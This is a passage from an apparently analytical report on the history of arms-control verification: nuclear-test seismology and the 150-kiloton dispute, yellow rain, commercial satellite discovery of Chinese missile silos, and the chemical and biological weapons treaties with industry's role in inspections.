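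It is hard to say how much of this the analysts caused. Gorbachev also faced a failing economy, and he gained a good deal of authority over the armed forces by luck. In May 1987 a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss the defence minister. The analysts gave him arguments for cuts, but they could not order the defence ministry to open its files.

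### Do experts persuade leaders, or do leaders choose them?

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, thinks that experts can change what governments want. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) he applies the idea of an epistemic community, a network of people with a recognised claim to expert knowledge on a policy question. Its members share basic values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear-armed states, so leaders relied heavily on theory to predict what one would be like. Adler argues that a group of American scientists and strategists supplied the theory. The US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two missile-defence sites.

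The central idea, which was far from obvious, was that defending your own cities can make you less safe because the other side will build more missiles to get through. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research group, reproduces a Soviet diplomat's memory of a lunch in January 1964, at which the head of the US disarmament agency suggested that both countries give up large ABM systems. Such a system would have cost the United States at least $15 billion to $20 billion. At the time, the Soviet position was that "defense is moral and offense is immoral", and Moscow was already building its own system. According to the account, American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders. This supports Adler, but the United States was building Safeguard by 1972, and Soviet leaders may simply have signed because they feared losing a race in missile defence.

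Critics of the thesis object that leaders choose the experts who suit them and use their knowledge to justify decisions already made. Much evidence supports this objection. Spinardi notes that Eisenhower and Kennedy readily accepted their science advisers' doubts about missile defence, but Nixon ignored similar doubts from his own advisers and disbanded their committee in 1973. Roosevelt consulted Pratt after the General Board gave an answer he disliked, and Gorbachev promoted analysts who already favoured cuts.

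Adler's account leaves room for this, since he treats political selection as one step in how an idea spreads. Leaders can also choose only among ideas that somebody has already worked out. In 1972 Nixon signed a treaty much closer to the views of the scientists he had ignored than to his own plan for twelve sites. One reason is that experts could be heard in places he did not control. The scientists he turned away went to the Senate and came within one vote of stopping Safeguard. Soviet analysts had no comparable second audience until late in Gorbachev's rule, so their influence depended much more on whether the leader wanted to listen.

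## How outside scientists came to check official claims

The scientists who opposed Safeguard could check the physics of missile defence themselves, but they got most of their facts about the system from the government. Scientists who studied nuclear tests eventually had their own data, because instruments in other countries can record the vibrations from an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away. By the 1980s American academics, who had learned to analyse such data largely with Pentagon funding, were using it to dispute their own government's account of Soviet testing.

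### How seismologists measure an explosion

To detect an underground nuclear test, a seismologist must pick its vibrations out of the background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic. Good instruments can do this from far away. In July 1985 seismometers in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from a distance of 3,800 kilometres, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

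To tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, seismologists use location and depth, which alone rule out more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union because they are too deep or in an implausible place for a test. For the rest, they examine the waves. A bomb pushes outward on all sides of its cavity, so it sends out compressional waves (P waves) with about the same strength in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves. No single method is fully reliable, so analysts combine several. Quarry blasts are hard to tell from tests because they are also explosions, but mines usually fire their charges about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern.

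The next step is to work out the yield, the energy the bomb released. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the P wave:

magnitude = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They then convert the magnitude into a yield using explosions whose yield they already know:

M = a + b log Y + bias correction

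The constants that relate an explosion's seismic magnitude (M) to its yield in kilotons (Y) depend on the type of wave. The US government classified the constants it used, but it had published the yields of enough Nevada tests for outsiders to calculate their own. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives log Y = 1.25M − 4.95 for large explosions in Nevada.

The bias correction allows for local rock. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot, possibly even partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan, and anyone using the Nevada formula has to subtract something from the magnitude first. The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2, for which the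 formula gives the following yields:

| Bias subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | about 173 kilotons |

Each tenth of a unit of seismic magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. An official who chose the correction could therefore come close to deciding whether a test was judged to exceed the treaty limit of 150 kilotons.

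### The Geneva experts and their one explosion

In the 1950s, governments did nearly all monitoring of nuclear tests, mostly in secret. The US Air Force ran the American system, and in September 1949 one of its planes collected the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. Outside government, only a few dozen institutions practised seismology, and they rarely shared their paper records.

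President Eisenhower refused to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests until scientists had agreed on how to police one. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to seek that agreement. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, treated the meeting as purely technical and did not expect the scientists to need political guidance.

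This Conference of Experts proposed a network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. According to the National Security Archive, the experts concluded that the network would detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, but they were vague about who would staff the posts. They also estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published that year in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explained that inspectors would have to visit the suspicious sites and search 40 to 80 square miles each time.

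The experts had to extrapolate from the seismic records of a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

### Two formulas from the same tests

In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground explosions, and five of them produced useful signals. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data suggested that small tests would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but scientists from both sides met again in November 1959.

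The American and Soviet scientists could not agree on what the data showed. The Americans fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference of about half a unit greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes at least as large as a one-kiloton test. The Americans calculated about 25,000 a year, while the Soviets first estimated 7,400 and later 3,000.

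The scientists also argued about decoupling, a way to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The pressure spreads over such a large area of the cavity wall that the rock springs back instead of breaking, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, had suggested the problem to scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, which might hide a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might strengthen the signal.

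Barth read the transcripts and found that every scientist's technical position matched his nationality. He found no evidence that either side was arguing in bad faith, and the data were so limited that honest people could read them either way. Hans Bethe defended the decoupling theory even though he wanted a test ban, which is a good reason to think that the Americans, at least, were not just supporting a policy.

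Later experiments showed that the RAND scientists were right that decoupling works, but that the factor of 300 was too high. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put the reduction in seismic signal at a factor of about 70 for low-frequency waves and 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones. It judged decoupling implausible above ten kilotons because nobody could secretly dig a cavity large and strong enough. The argument had already affected policy before the 1966 test. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans, but not underground testing.

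### Vela Uniform

The disagreement in Geneva brought seismologists a lot of money. Barth reports that the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later DARPA, ran a research programme called Vela Uniform. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the programme's early years, starts from the US policy of signing a test ban only if it came with an effective control system.

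Vela Uniform paid for about 120 stations with identical instruments in some 60 countries. Researchers anywhere could get copies of the records cheaply. Universities hired seismologists, who trained students. Some of these researchers used the new records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, who later became a leading critic of the government's claims about Soviet tests.

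The Pentagon needed to know how seismic waves travel through the whole Earth, which required stations in dozens of countries and far more scientists than the Air Force employed. It could have kept the research inside the Air Force, but doing it openly was probably the only practical way to get both. The Pentagon gained a great deal of expertise this way, though it gave up control over who could use it.

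### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate did not ratify it, but both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976. Over the next few years, the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan rose from about 5.8 to 6.2. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

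Evernden and Marsh blame the bias correction. Studies inside the Defense Department had shown in the early 1970s that P waves from the two sites were not comparable, and the department had cleared the studies for publication. The government did not accept this until 1977, and then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence presented at the time favoured at least 0.4.

Seismologists had several ways to test the number. One used surface waves, which travel above most of the hot rock under Nevada and so lose little energy there. Comparing them with P waves gave a bias of about 0.35 to 0.45. A second method used the arrival times of P waves at a station at Semipalatinsk, because the hot rock that weakens waves also slows them down. These times, which the Soviet Union had published for decades in its earthquake bulletins, suggested a bias of 0.45.

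US intelligence on Soviet warheads provided a rough check. A correction of 0.2 gave estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large Soviet tests from before 1976, which matched no known purpose for a Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 or 0.4 gave 300 to 500 kilotons, in line with the warheads the CIA thought the Soviet Union was deploying.

The critics' estimates of the largest Soviet tests differed. Sykes and his colleagues used a bias of 0.35 and both types of wave, and found that the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction but still got about 175 kilotons for the five largest. They suspected that the local rock or a small error in the formula explained the excess, and thought the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from exceeding the limit by 25 kilotons. The estimates therefore depended on other uncertain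 numbers besides the bias, and seismology alone could not prove that every test had stayed under the limit.

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern of tests and found that, with a low correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. About as many American tests were over the limit by the same method. Random error should produce this result, because about half of the tests conducted at exactly 150 kilotons will be measured as slightly larger. The Livermore weapons laboratory had also found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty.

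Many government experts, including some at Livermore, already doubted the accusation, but they had less freedom than outside scientists to say so. Paul Richards, a Columbia seismologist, testified to the House intelligence committee in 1986. Before the government released his testimony, censors removed words from the passage on the bias, and Evernden and Marsh could only guess what they were. Other people could use published research to make the argument without waiting for the censors.

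### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Nobody in the West had seismic records from close to the Soviet test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, got them by approaching the Soviet Academy of Sciences. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement in Moscow with Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who advised Gorbachev on missile defence. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, describes plans for three American stations near Semipalatinsk and Soviet stations in return. Scientists from three American universities set up the first American station on 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

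The Soviet Union had paused its testing the previous August, so there were no nuclear explosions to record. The stations could still measure background noise and how well the local rock carried waves. The Soviet side later set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons near the test site, and the stations recorded them at distances of 200 to 650 kilometres. The Office of Technology Assessment called the recordings "very impressive" because they contained high-frequency waves, which decoupling muffles least. It added that experts disagreed on how far the results would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union.

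The project depended partly on governments. Gorbachev wanted a test ban and gained from being seen to invite inspection, and the Americans could work only where he allowed them. The US National Science Foundation also paid for analysis of the data, according to a grant record on Grantome. But within six weeks of signing, the NRDC had American scientists operating instruments beside a secret Soviet site, which was useful evidence against the view that Moscow would never permit it.

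The two governments followed in 1988 with a joint experiment at each other's test sites. Their teams lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed gave the yield without assumptions about distant rock. Later estimates put the bias at about 0.35. The treaty finally took effect in 1990, after the governments agreed on new verification rules. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the dispute showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political purposes. Van Der Vink had directed the study for Congress and Paine worked for the NRDC, so neither was a neutral observer.

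### Yellow rain

In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons called trichothecene mycotoxins against rebels and villagers in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described attacks with yellow rain and handed over leaves with yellow spots.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who had advised the US arms control agency in the 1960s, examined the spots with colleagues and found that they consisted mostly of hollow pollen grains. Giant Asian honey bees digest the protein in pollen and excrete the shells, as the magazine Distillations explains, and the team found about as much mycotoxin on ordinary plants elsewhere in the region. In March 1984, Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert from Yale, were walking in a Thai forest when bees defecated on them from about 50 feet up. The shower lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots per square metre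 on their clothes and Land Rover, according to a newspaper report that April, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*.

From 1986, the government released many of its documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Time* reported that an American team sent to investigate had found no proof of chemical warfare, and that alleged witnesses had taken back their stories. *The Yellow Rain Affair*, a later review that Meselson co-wrote, concludes that the evidence fits explanations involving no chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents.

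The bees explain the spots very well, but not why people fell ill and died. Meselson's side attributed the illnesses and deaths mainly to ordinary diseases, an explanation many Hmong refugees from Laos have never accepted. Jonathan Tucker, who reviewed both sides, still called the episode a mystery and noted that the United States had not withdrawn the charge. Outsiders had a harder task in this case than with nuclear tests, because a few laboratories had a limited number of leaves of uncertain history, and nobody could go back and record the alleged attacks from another location.

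### Missile silos in the desert

For most of the Cold War, only governments had detailed satellite pictures. This began to change in 1986, when ABC News used images from SPOT, a French commercial satellite, to confirm the Chernobyl accident. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* describes how falling launch costs later led to large fleets of small satellites. One company, Planet, had more than 200 in 2021.

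That June, *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) reported that Decker Eveleth had used Planet's images to find 120 silos for intercontinental missiles under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Eveleth was about to start as a student at the institute where his co-author, Jeffrey Lewis, worked. In July Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, found a second field near Hami. In August a US Air Force research institute disclosed a possible third.

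Planet's images were less sharp than the best ones on the market, but they covered the whole desert repeatedly. In an article by Planet, which had a commercial interest in the claim, Lewis said that nobody could have found the field with high-resolution images alone, because each one covers so little ground. Once the analysts knew where to look, they ordered sharper images.

The discoveries revealed something the US government had not announced, though American intelligence may well have known about it. TWZ's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile* reported that the head of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, seemed pleased and suggested that people keep looking. A private discovery can help officials, who can discuss it without exposing their own sources.

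The pictures could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos, and even the number of silos was partly a projection. At Hami, shelters covered only 14 construction sites, and workers had cleared ground for another 19. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* estimated an eventual total of about 110 from the outline of the grid.

### What outsiders need

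Each of these checks began with a signal that the accused government could not hide. It is much less clear whether AI development produces such a signal. Outsiders also needed instruments they could afford. A university could buy a seismometer in 1965, but satellite images of a whole desert took another half century to become cheap enough for a student to search.

Open data mattered at least as much as instruments. Critics of the claim that the Soviet Union was cheating relied on published American yields, shared station records and Soviet earthquake bulletins, all of which had been released for other purposes.

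The outside scientists also needed secure jobs. Sykes and Meselson were professors, and the Pentagon could not take away their staff as the Atomic Energy Commission had taken away Tamplin's. Evernden and Marsh were on the public payroll, at the US Geological Survey and Argonne National Laboratory, and their article carries a notice that its views are not those of their employers. But neither depended on the officials who had made the accusation.

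Official claims are hard to check when the signal is very faint, as in a dispute that began in February 2026. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports an American claim that China secretly tested a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. Ben Dando, a Norwegian seismologist, told OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that a nuclear test of this magnitude would have yielded perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if China had set off the device in a cavity. The head of the international test-ban organisation said the station had picked up two tiny events 12 seconds apart, too small for anyone to identify the cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*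 compared commercial images from before and after the alleged test and found the claim difficult to verify.

The US government may have secret intelligence that settles the matter, but outsiders cannot check it. The government is also once again paying to improve seismology. On 30 September, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons set off conventional explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links this experiment to the accusation against China.

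Working outside government does not protect scientists from foreign governments. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China on spying charges since November 2024, according to supporters and a US senator cited in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). Other scientists with relatives or fieldwork in China may now hesitate to publish on Lop Nur.

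## Chemical and biological weapons treaties and the companies that held the knowledge

A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a chemical plant that switches from pesticide to nerve agent produces no such signal. Outsiders usually have to go inside to find out what it is making, and there they depend on people who know the process, most of whom work for the company. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that is one reaction step from mustard gas. Biological plants pose the same problem, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

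Governments have one treaty against chemical weapons and another against biological weapons. International inspectors visit chemical plants in most of the world, but the biological treaty has no inspectors.

### The Geneva Protocol and the American chemists

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee concluded that governments could not restrict research on new gases, or the manufacture of gases that industry also used. It proposed banning gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of civilians. The American experts wanted no limits on poison gas, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The US delegation overruled them by appealing to public opinion, and the five main powers signed a ban on using gas in war. The ban never took effect because France objected to the submarine rules in the same treaty.

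In May 1925 Senator Theodore Burton, an American delegate to a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. The conference consulted chemists and physiologists, who reported that the materials needed to make it were all in everyday industrial use. André Mayer, a French professor, saw "very little difference" between making medicines and making war gases. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. The delegates gave up on restricting trade and wrote the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but still allowed countries to develop, make and store them (The Trench, *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1*, 2015).

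The United States had started the discussion, but it did not ratify the protocol for fifty years. In August 1925 more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles and passed resolutions calling the ban a danger to the country. They argued that the ban meant giving up a humane weapon and going back to butchery. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the protocol in 1926, but the chemical industry and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service lobbied hard against it. EBSCO also lists the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons as opponents. The protocol's supporters withdrew it after one day of debate because they expected to lose.

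The Office of Technology Assessment says that companies that had made gas during the First World War lobbied "successfully" against the protocol. They got the result they wanted, but the veterans' groups represented far more voters. The chemists' influence probably came mostly from their expertise, which let them tell senators with some authority that gas was humane. Opponents of the protocol often cited the low death rates among gassed soldiers. But many of those soldiers had masks, which civilians in a bombed city might not have, and there were no statistics yet on long-term illness.

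The American Chemical Society had changed its position by 1970, as its president, Alan Nixon (1973), reminded the Senate in a letter. The United States finally ratified the protocol in 1975.

### Banning purposes instead of substances

In 1932 a committee of the League of Nations' disarmament conference proposed to ban the use of any harmful substance to injure an enemy, whatever it was made of. This would ban chemical weapons without banning chemicals that industry needed. The committee's *Report to the General Commission* (1932) starts from the idea that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The committee refused to write a list of banned substances, which would have covered only known poisons and needed constant updating.

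The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both use this approach, which lawyers now call the general purpose criterion. Under the chemical treaty, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose.

The rule has continued to work well. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) predicted that any list would go out of date because ordinary research would discover new poisons and somebody would find a peaceful use for an old one. Both have happened. Doctors have treated cancer with nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, since the 1940s. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with one of the Novichok nerve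 agents. The chemical treaty's lists did not include Novichoks until 2020, but the treaty had banned them as weapons from the start.

Inspectors can measure a chemical, but they have to infer what it is for. The committee considered the obvious signs that a chemical was meant for weapons and found a possible innocent explanation for each. A company with a large stock of dye ingredients might expect fashions to change, and a government that paid for an arsenic plant might want to fight tropical disease. An inspector had to know the business to judge whether an amount was abnormal, and even manufacturers often misjudged how much to produce.

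The committee also thought that factory inspectors would have to supervise almost the whole chemical industry and would expose its trade secrets, and that a determined cheat could still evade them. It concluded that a ban on preparing for chemical war would have little practical effect. It was even more pessimistic about biological weapons, because every bacteriological laboratory and many hospitals kept dangerous microbes.

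### How chemical companies helped to write a treaty

Sixty years later, governments agreed to do what the committee had considered impractical and ban the production and possession of chemical weapons. The talks began in Geneva in the early 1970s and ended in 1992. By then American chemical companies had gone from opposing chemical weapons treaties to supporting them.

During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange made military work a liability for chemical companies. The makers of Agent Orange later paid about $180 million to settle a lawsuit by veterans. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and further damaged the industry's reputation. In 1990 two companies refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for its new nerve gas weapons.

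The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of US production capacity, began supporting a treaty in 1978. Its members no longer made money from chemical weapons and would have looked terrible opposing a ban. They also preferred helping to write the treaty to receiving a finished one from diplomats. From 1987, executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials.

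In September 1989, trade associations representing about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production pledged their support for a chemical weapons ban at a conference in Canberra, Australia. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. An industry forum then met regularly in Geneva and helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. IDSA (2012), an Indian research institute, considers the support of industry and civil society critical to many countries' later ratification of the treaty.

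The negotiators could also learn from trial inspections. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries held them, many at working chemical plants, and reported the results in Geneva. The first American trial took place in February 1989. Inspectors could usually use a plant's equipment, records and a few samples to confirm what it was making, but they needed to agree in advance on where they could go. Plants that made many products in the same equipment were harder to check. Britain also ran practice inspections at its own military sites, and its officials concluded that they could let inspectors in almost anywhere if the hosts could cover anything secret.

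In June 1991 the chemical associations asked for wider inspections than governments had planned. The draft treaty focused on plants that made certain dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of any plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, provided the procedures protected business secrets. This would have put some of the burden on their foreign competitors and made it riskier for a government to cheat in an ordinary factory.

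The US government initially liked the companies' proposal but then worked to narrow it, because it would have opened sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower version. The final treaty covers more plants than the earlier draft but fewer than the companies had proposed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, negotiators found it much harder to protect military secrets than commercial ones.

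### What a plant declares and what it can keep secret

The general purpose criterion defines what the treaty bans, but inspectors cannot check every chemical. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount above which a plant reports | Routine inspections |
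|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no commercial use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams | Regular, under an agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2: low to moderate commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | At most two a year, with 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3: high commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | Random, for plants making at least 200 tonnes, with 120 hours' notice |
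| Other organic chemicals | Too many to list | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Random, for plants making at least 200 tonnes, with 120 hours' notice |

Companies report to their own government each year, and the government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Officials first had to find the companies. In early 1993 the US arms control agency invited 2,400 firms to seminars on their new duties, and only 110 came. Some affected businesses hardly thought of themselves as chemical companies. The Australian foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* mentions makers of polyurethane foam and fabrics, who use flame retardants listed on Schedule 2.

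On a routine visit, inspectors look at the equipment, read records and may ask for samples. At most Schedule 2 plants, a written agreement sets in advance which areas they can enter and where they can take samples. If a process uses a secret catalyst, for example, the company can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between.

Governments can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The host can use managed access, which lets it cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. A host who refuses to show something must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. This can work because inspectors only need to know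 whether anyone is making or storing chemical weapons, and a plant can often prove that it isn't without revealing how it makes its product.

Equipment and chemical traces don't always show whether a plant has made nerve agents. A government that accepts poor safety and short-lived equipment can make them in an ordinary plant, and some pesticides leave similar traces. Inspectors then have to use judgement, and the company holds much of the knowledge they need. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations, points out that computers now run most reactions from a central control room. Electronic data may be the only record of what happened, and reading it takes considerable expertise. The council suggested training for inspectors and more contact with industry. It also noted that the OPCW prefers plant staff to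 collect and analyse samples. AI companies similarly run many of the tests on their own models.

The council insisted that routine inspections exist to build confidence, not to detect violations, and that governments should pursue violations through challenge inspections. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so on this reading companies faced only inspections meant to build confidence. Guidance from DESNZ, the UK energy department, says that inspections are also meant to deter violations. The deterrent is probably modest for any single plant. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to have 250 to 400 inspectors for more than 25,000 plants.

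### The biological treaty's missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. When Britain proposed such a treaty in 1968, it said that verification was technically impossible. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because it considered them militarily useless, so it did not press for inspections either. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

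President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1995 member governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the treaty. Under the draft that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented in 2001, countries would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Small teams would make short visits to randomly chosen sites, with plenty of notice, and the host country would decide how much they saw. Governments could also request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

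PhRMA, the trade association of large American drug companies, supported the treaty's aims but opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has spent years improving. If a visitor stole a few cells, a competitor could grow as many more as it wanted, which it could not do with a stolen chemical sample. Companies also feared that a visit would link their names to germ warfare.

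The companies had some reason to worry. In 1994 Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in the United States under an agreement on mutual visits between Russia, the United States and Britain. One was a plant in Indiana that the Army had built during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians afterwards suggested that the United States had kept the plant available for weapons.

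Supporters of the protocol answered that US drug regulators already inspected these plants and their records. The companies replied that an American official who leaked a trade secret could go to prison, while an international team might include people from a rival's home country. So they objected more to the inspectors than to inspection itself, and stricter rules for inspectors might have met some of their concerns.

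Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and several other countries held trial visits to vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s. Most reported that a small team of experts could judge whether a site's work matched its declaration, mainly by looking around, interviewing staff and reading documents. They also found that managed access protected company secrets and that visitors often did not need samples. The trials are good evidence that companies could have kept their secrets, but the hosts were cooperative and had nothing to hide, so the trials are only weak evidence that visitors would have caught a cheat.

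Iraq was a much harder test. UN inspectors went there after the 1991 Gulf War with far stronger powers than the protocol would have given. They suspected Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed plant, but could not prove anything for four years. They then learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. The League's committee had thought abnormal quantities too ambiguous as evidence, and this one convinced the inspectors only because they knew how much hospitals normally use.

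On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft and that no rewording would make it acceptable. He said the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would endanger biodefence and business secrets. The talks required consensus, so they stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

### Why the two treaties turned out differently

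Industry's position is the simplest explanation for why the chemical talks produced a treaty with inspections and the biological protocol failed, but it does not seem to be a complete one. Chemical companies wanted a treaty with inspections, while drug companies opposed routine visits. By 2001, however, the draft protocol gave drug companies much of what they had asked for, including the host's control over access, and the US government still rejected it. European drug companies had similar worries, yet their governments supported the protocol. In the chemical talks, the US government had also turned down the wider inspections that companies were offering.

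The technology explains more of why biological weapons are harder to police than chemical ones. A country needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, but it can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a small vial within days and then sterilise the equipment. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The project showed that they could, and a plant of that size would have been very hard to find.

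Still, the League's experts had made similar objections to chemical inspections in 1932, and governments later decided that imperfect inspections were worth having. Better instruments, managed access and help from companies had made inspection more practical. The biological trials suggest that visits could also have been useful, although less so than chemical inspections.

Government policy seems to have decided the US rejection of the biological weapons protocol. President George W. Bush's administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001 and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It had a specific objection to biological declarations and visits, which might have exposed a secret defence programme that included the Nevada plant. It also had less to lose than its predecessors had in the chemical weapons talks. Biological weapons were already illegal, so rejecting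 the protocol only meant going without inspections. If the chemical talks had failed in 1992, countries would have been free to keep making nerve gas.

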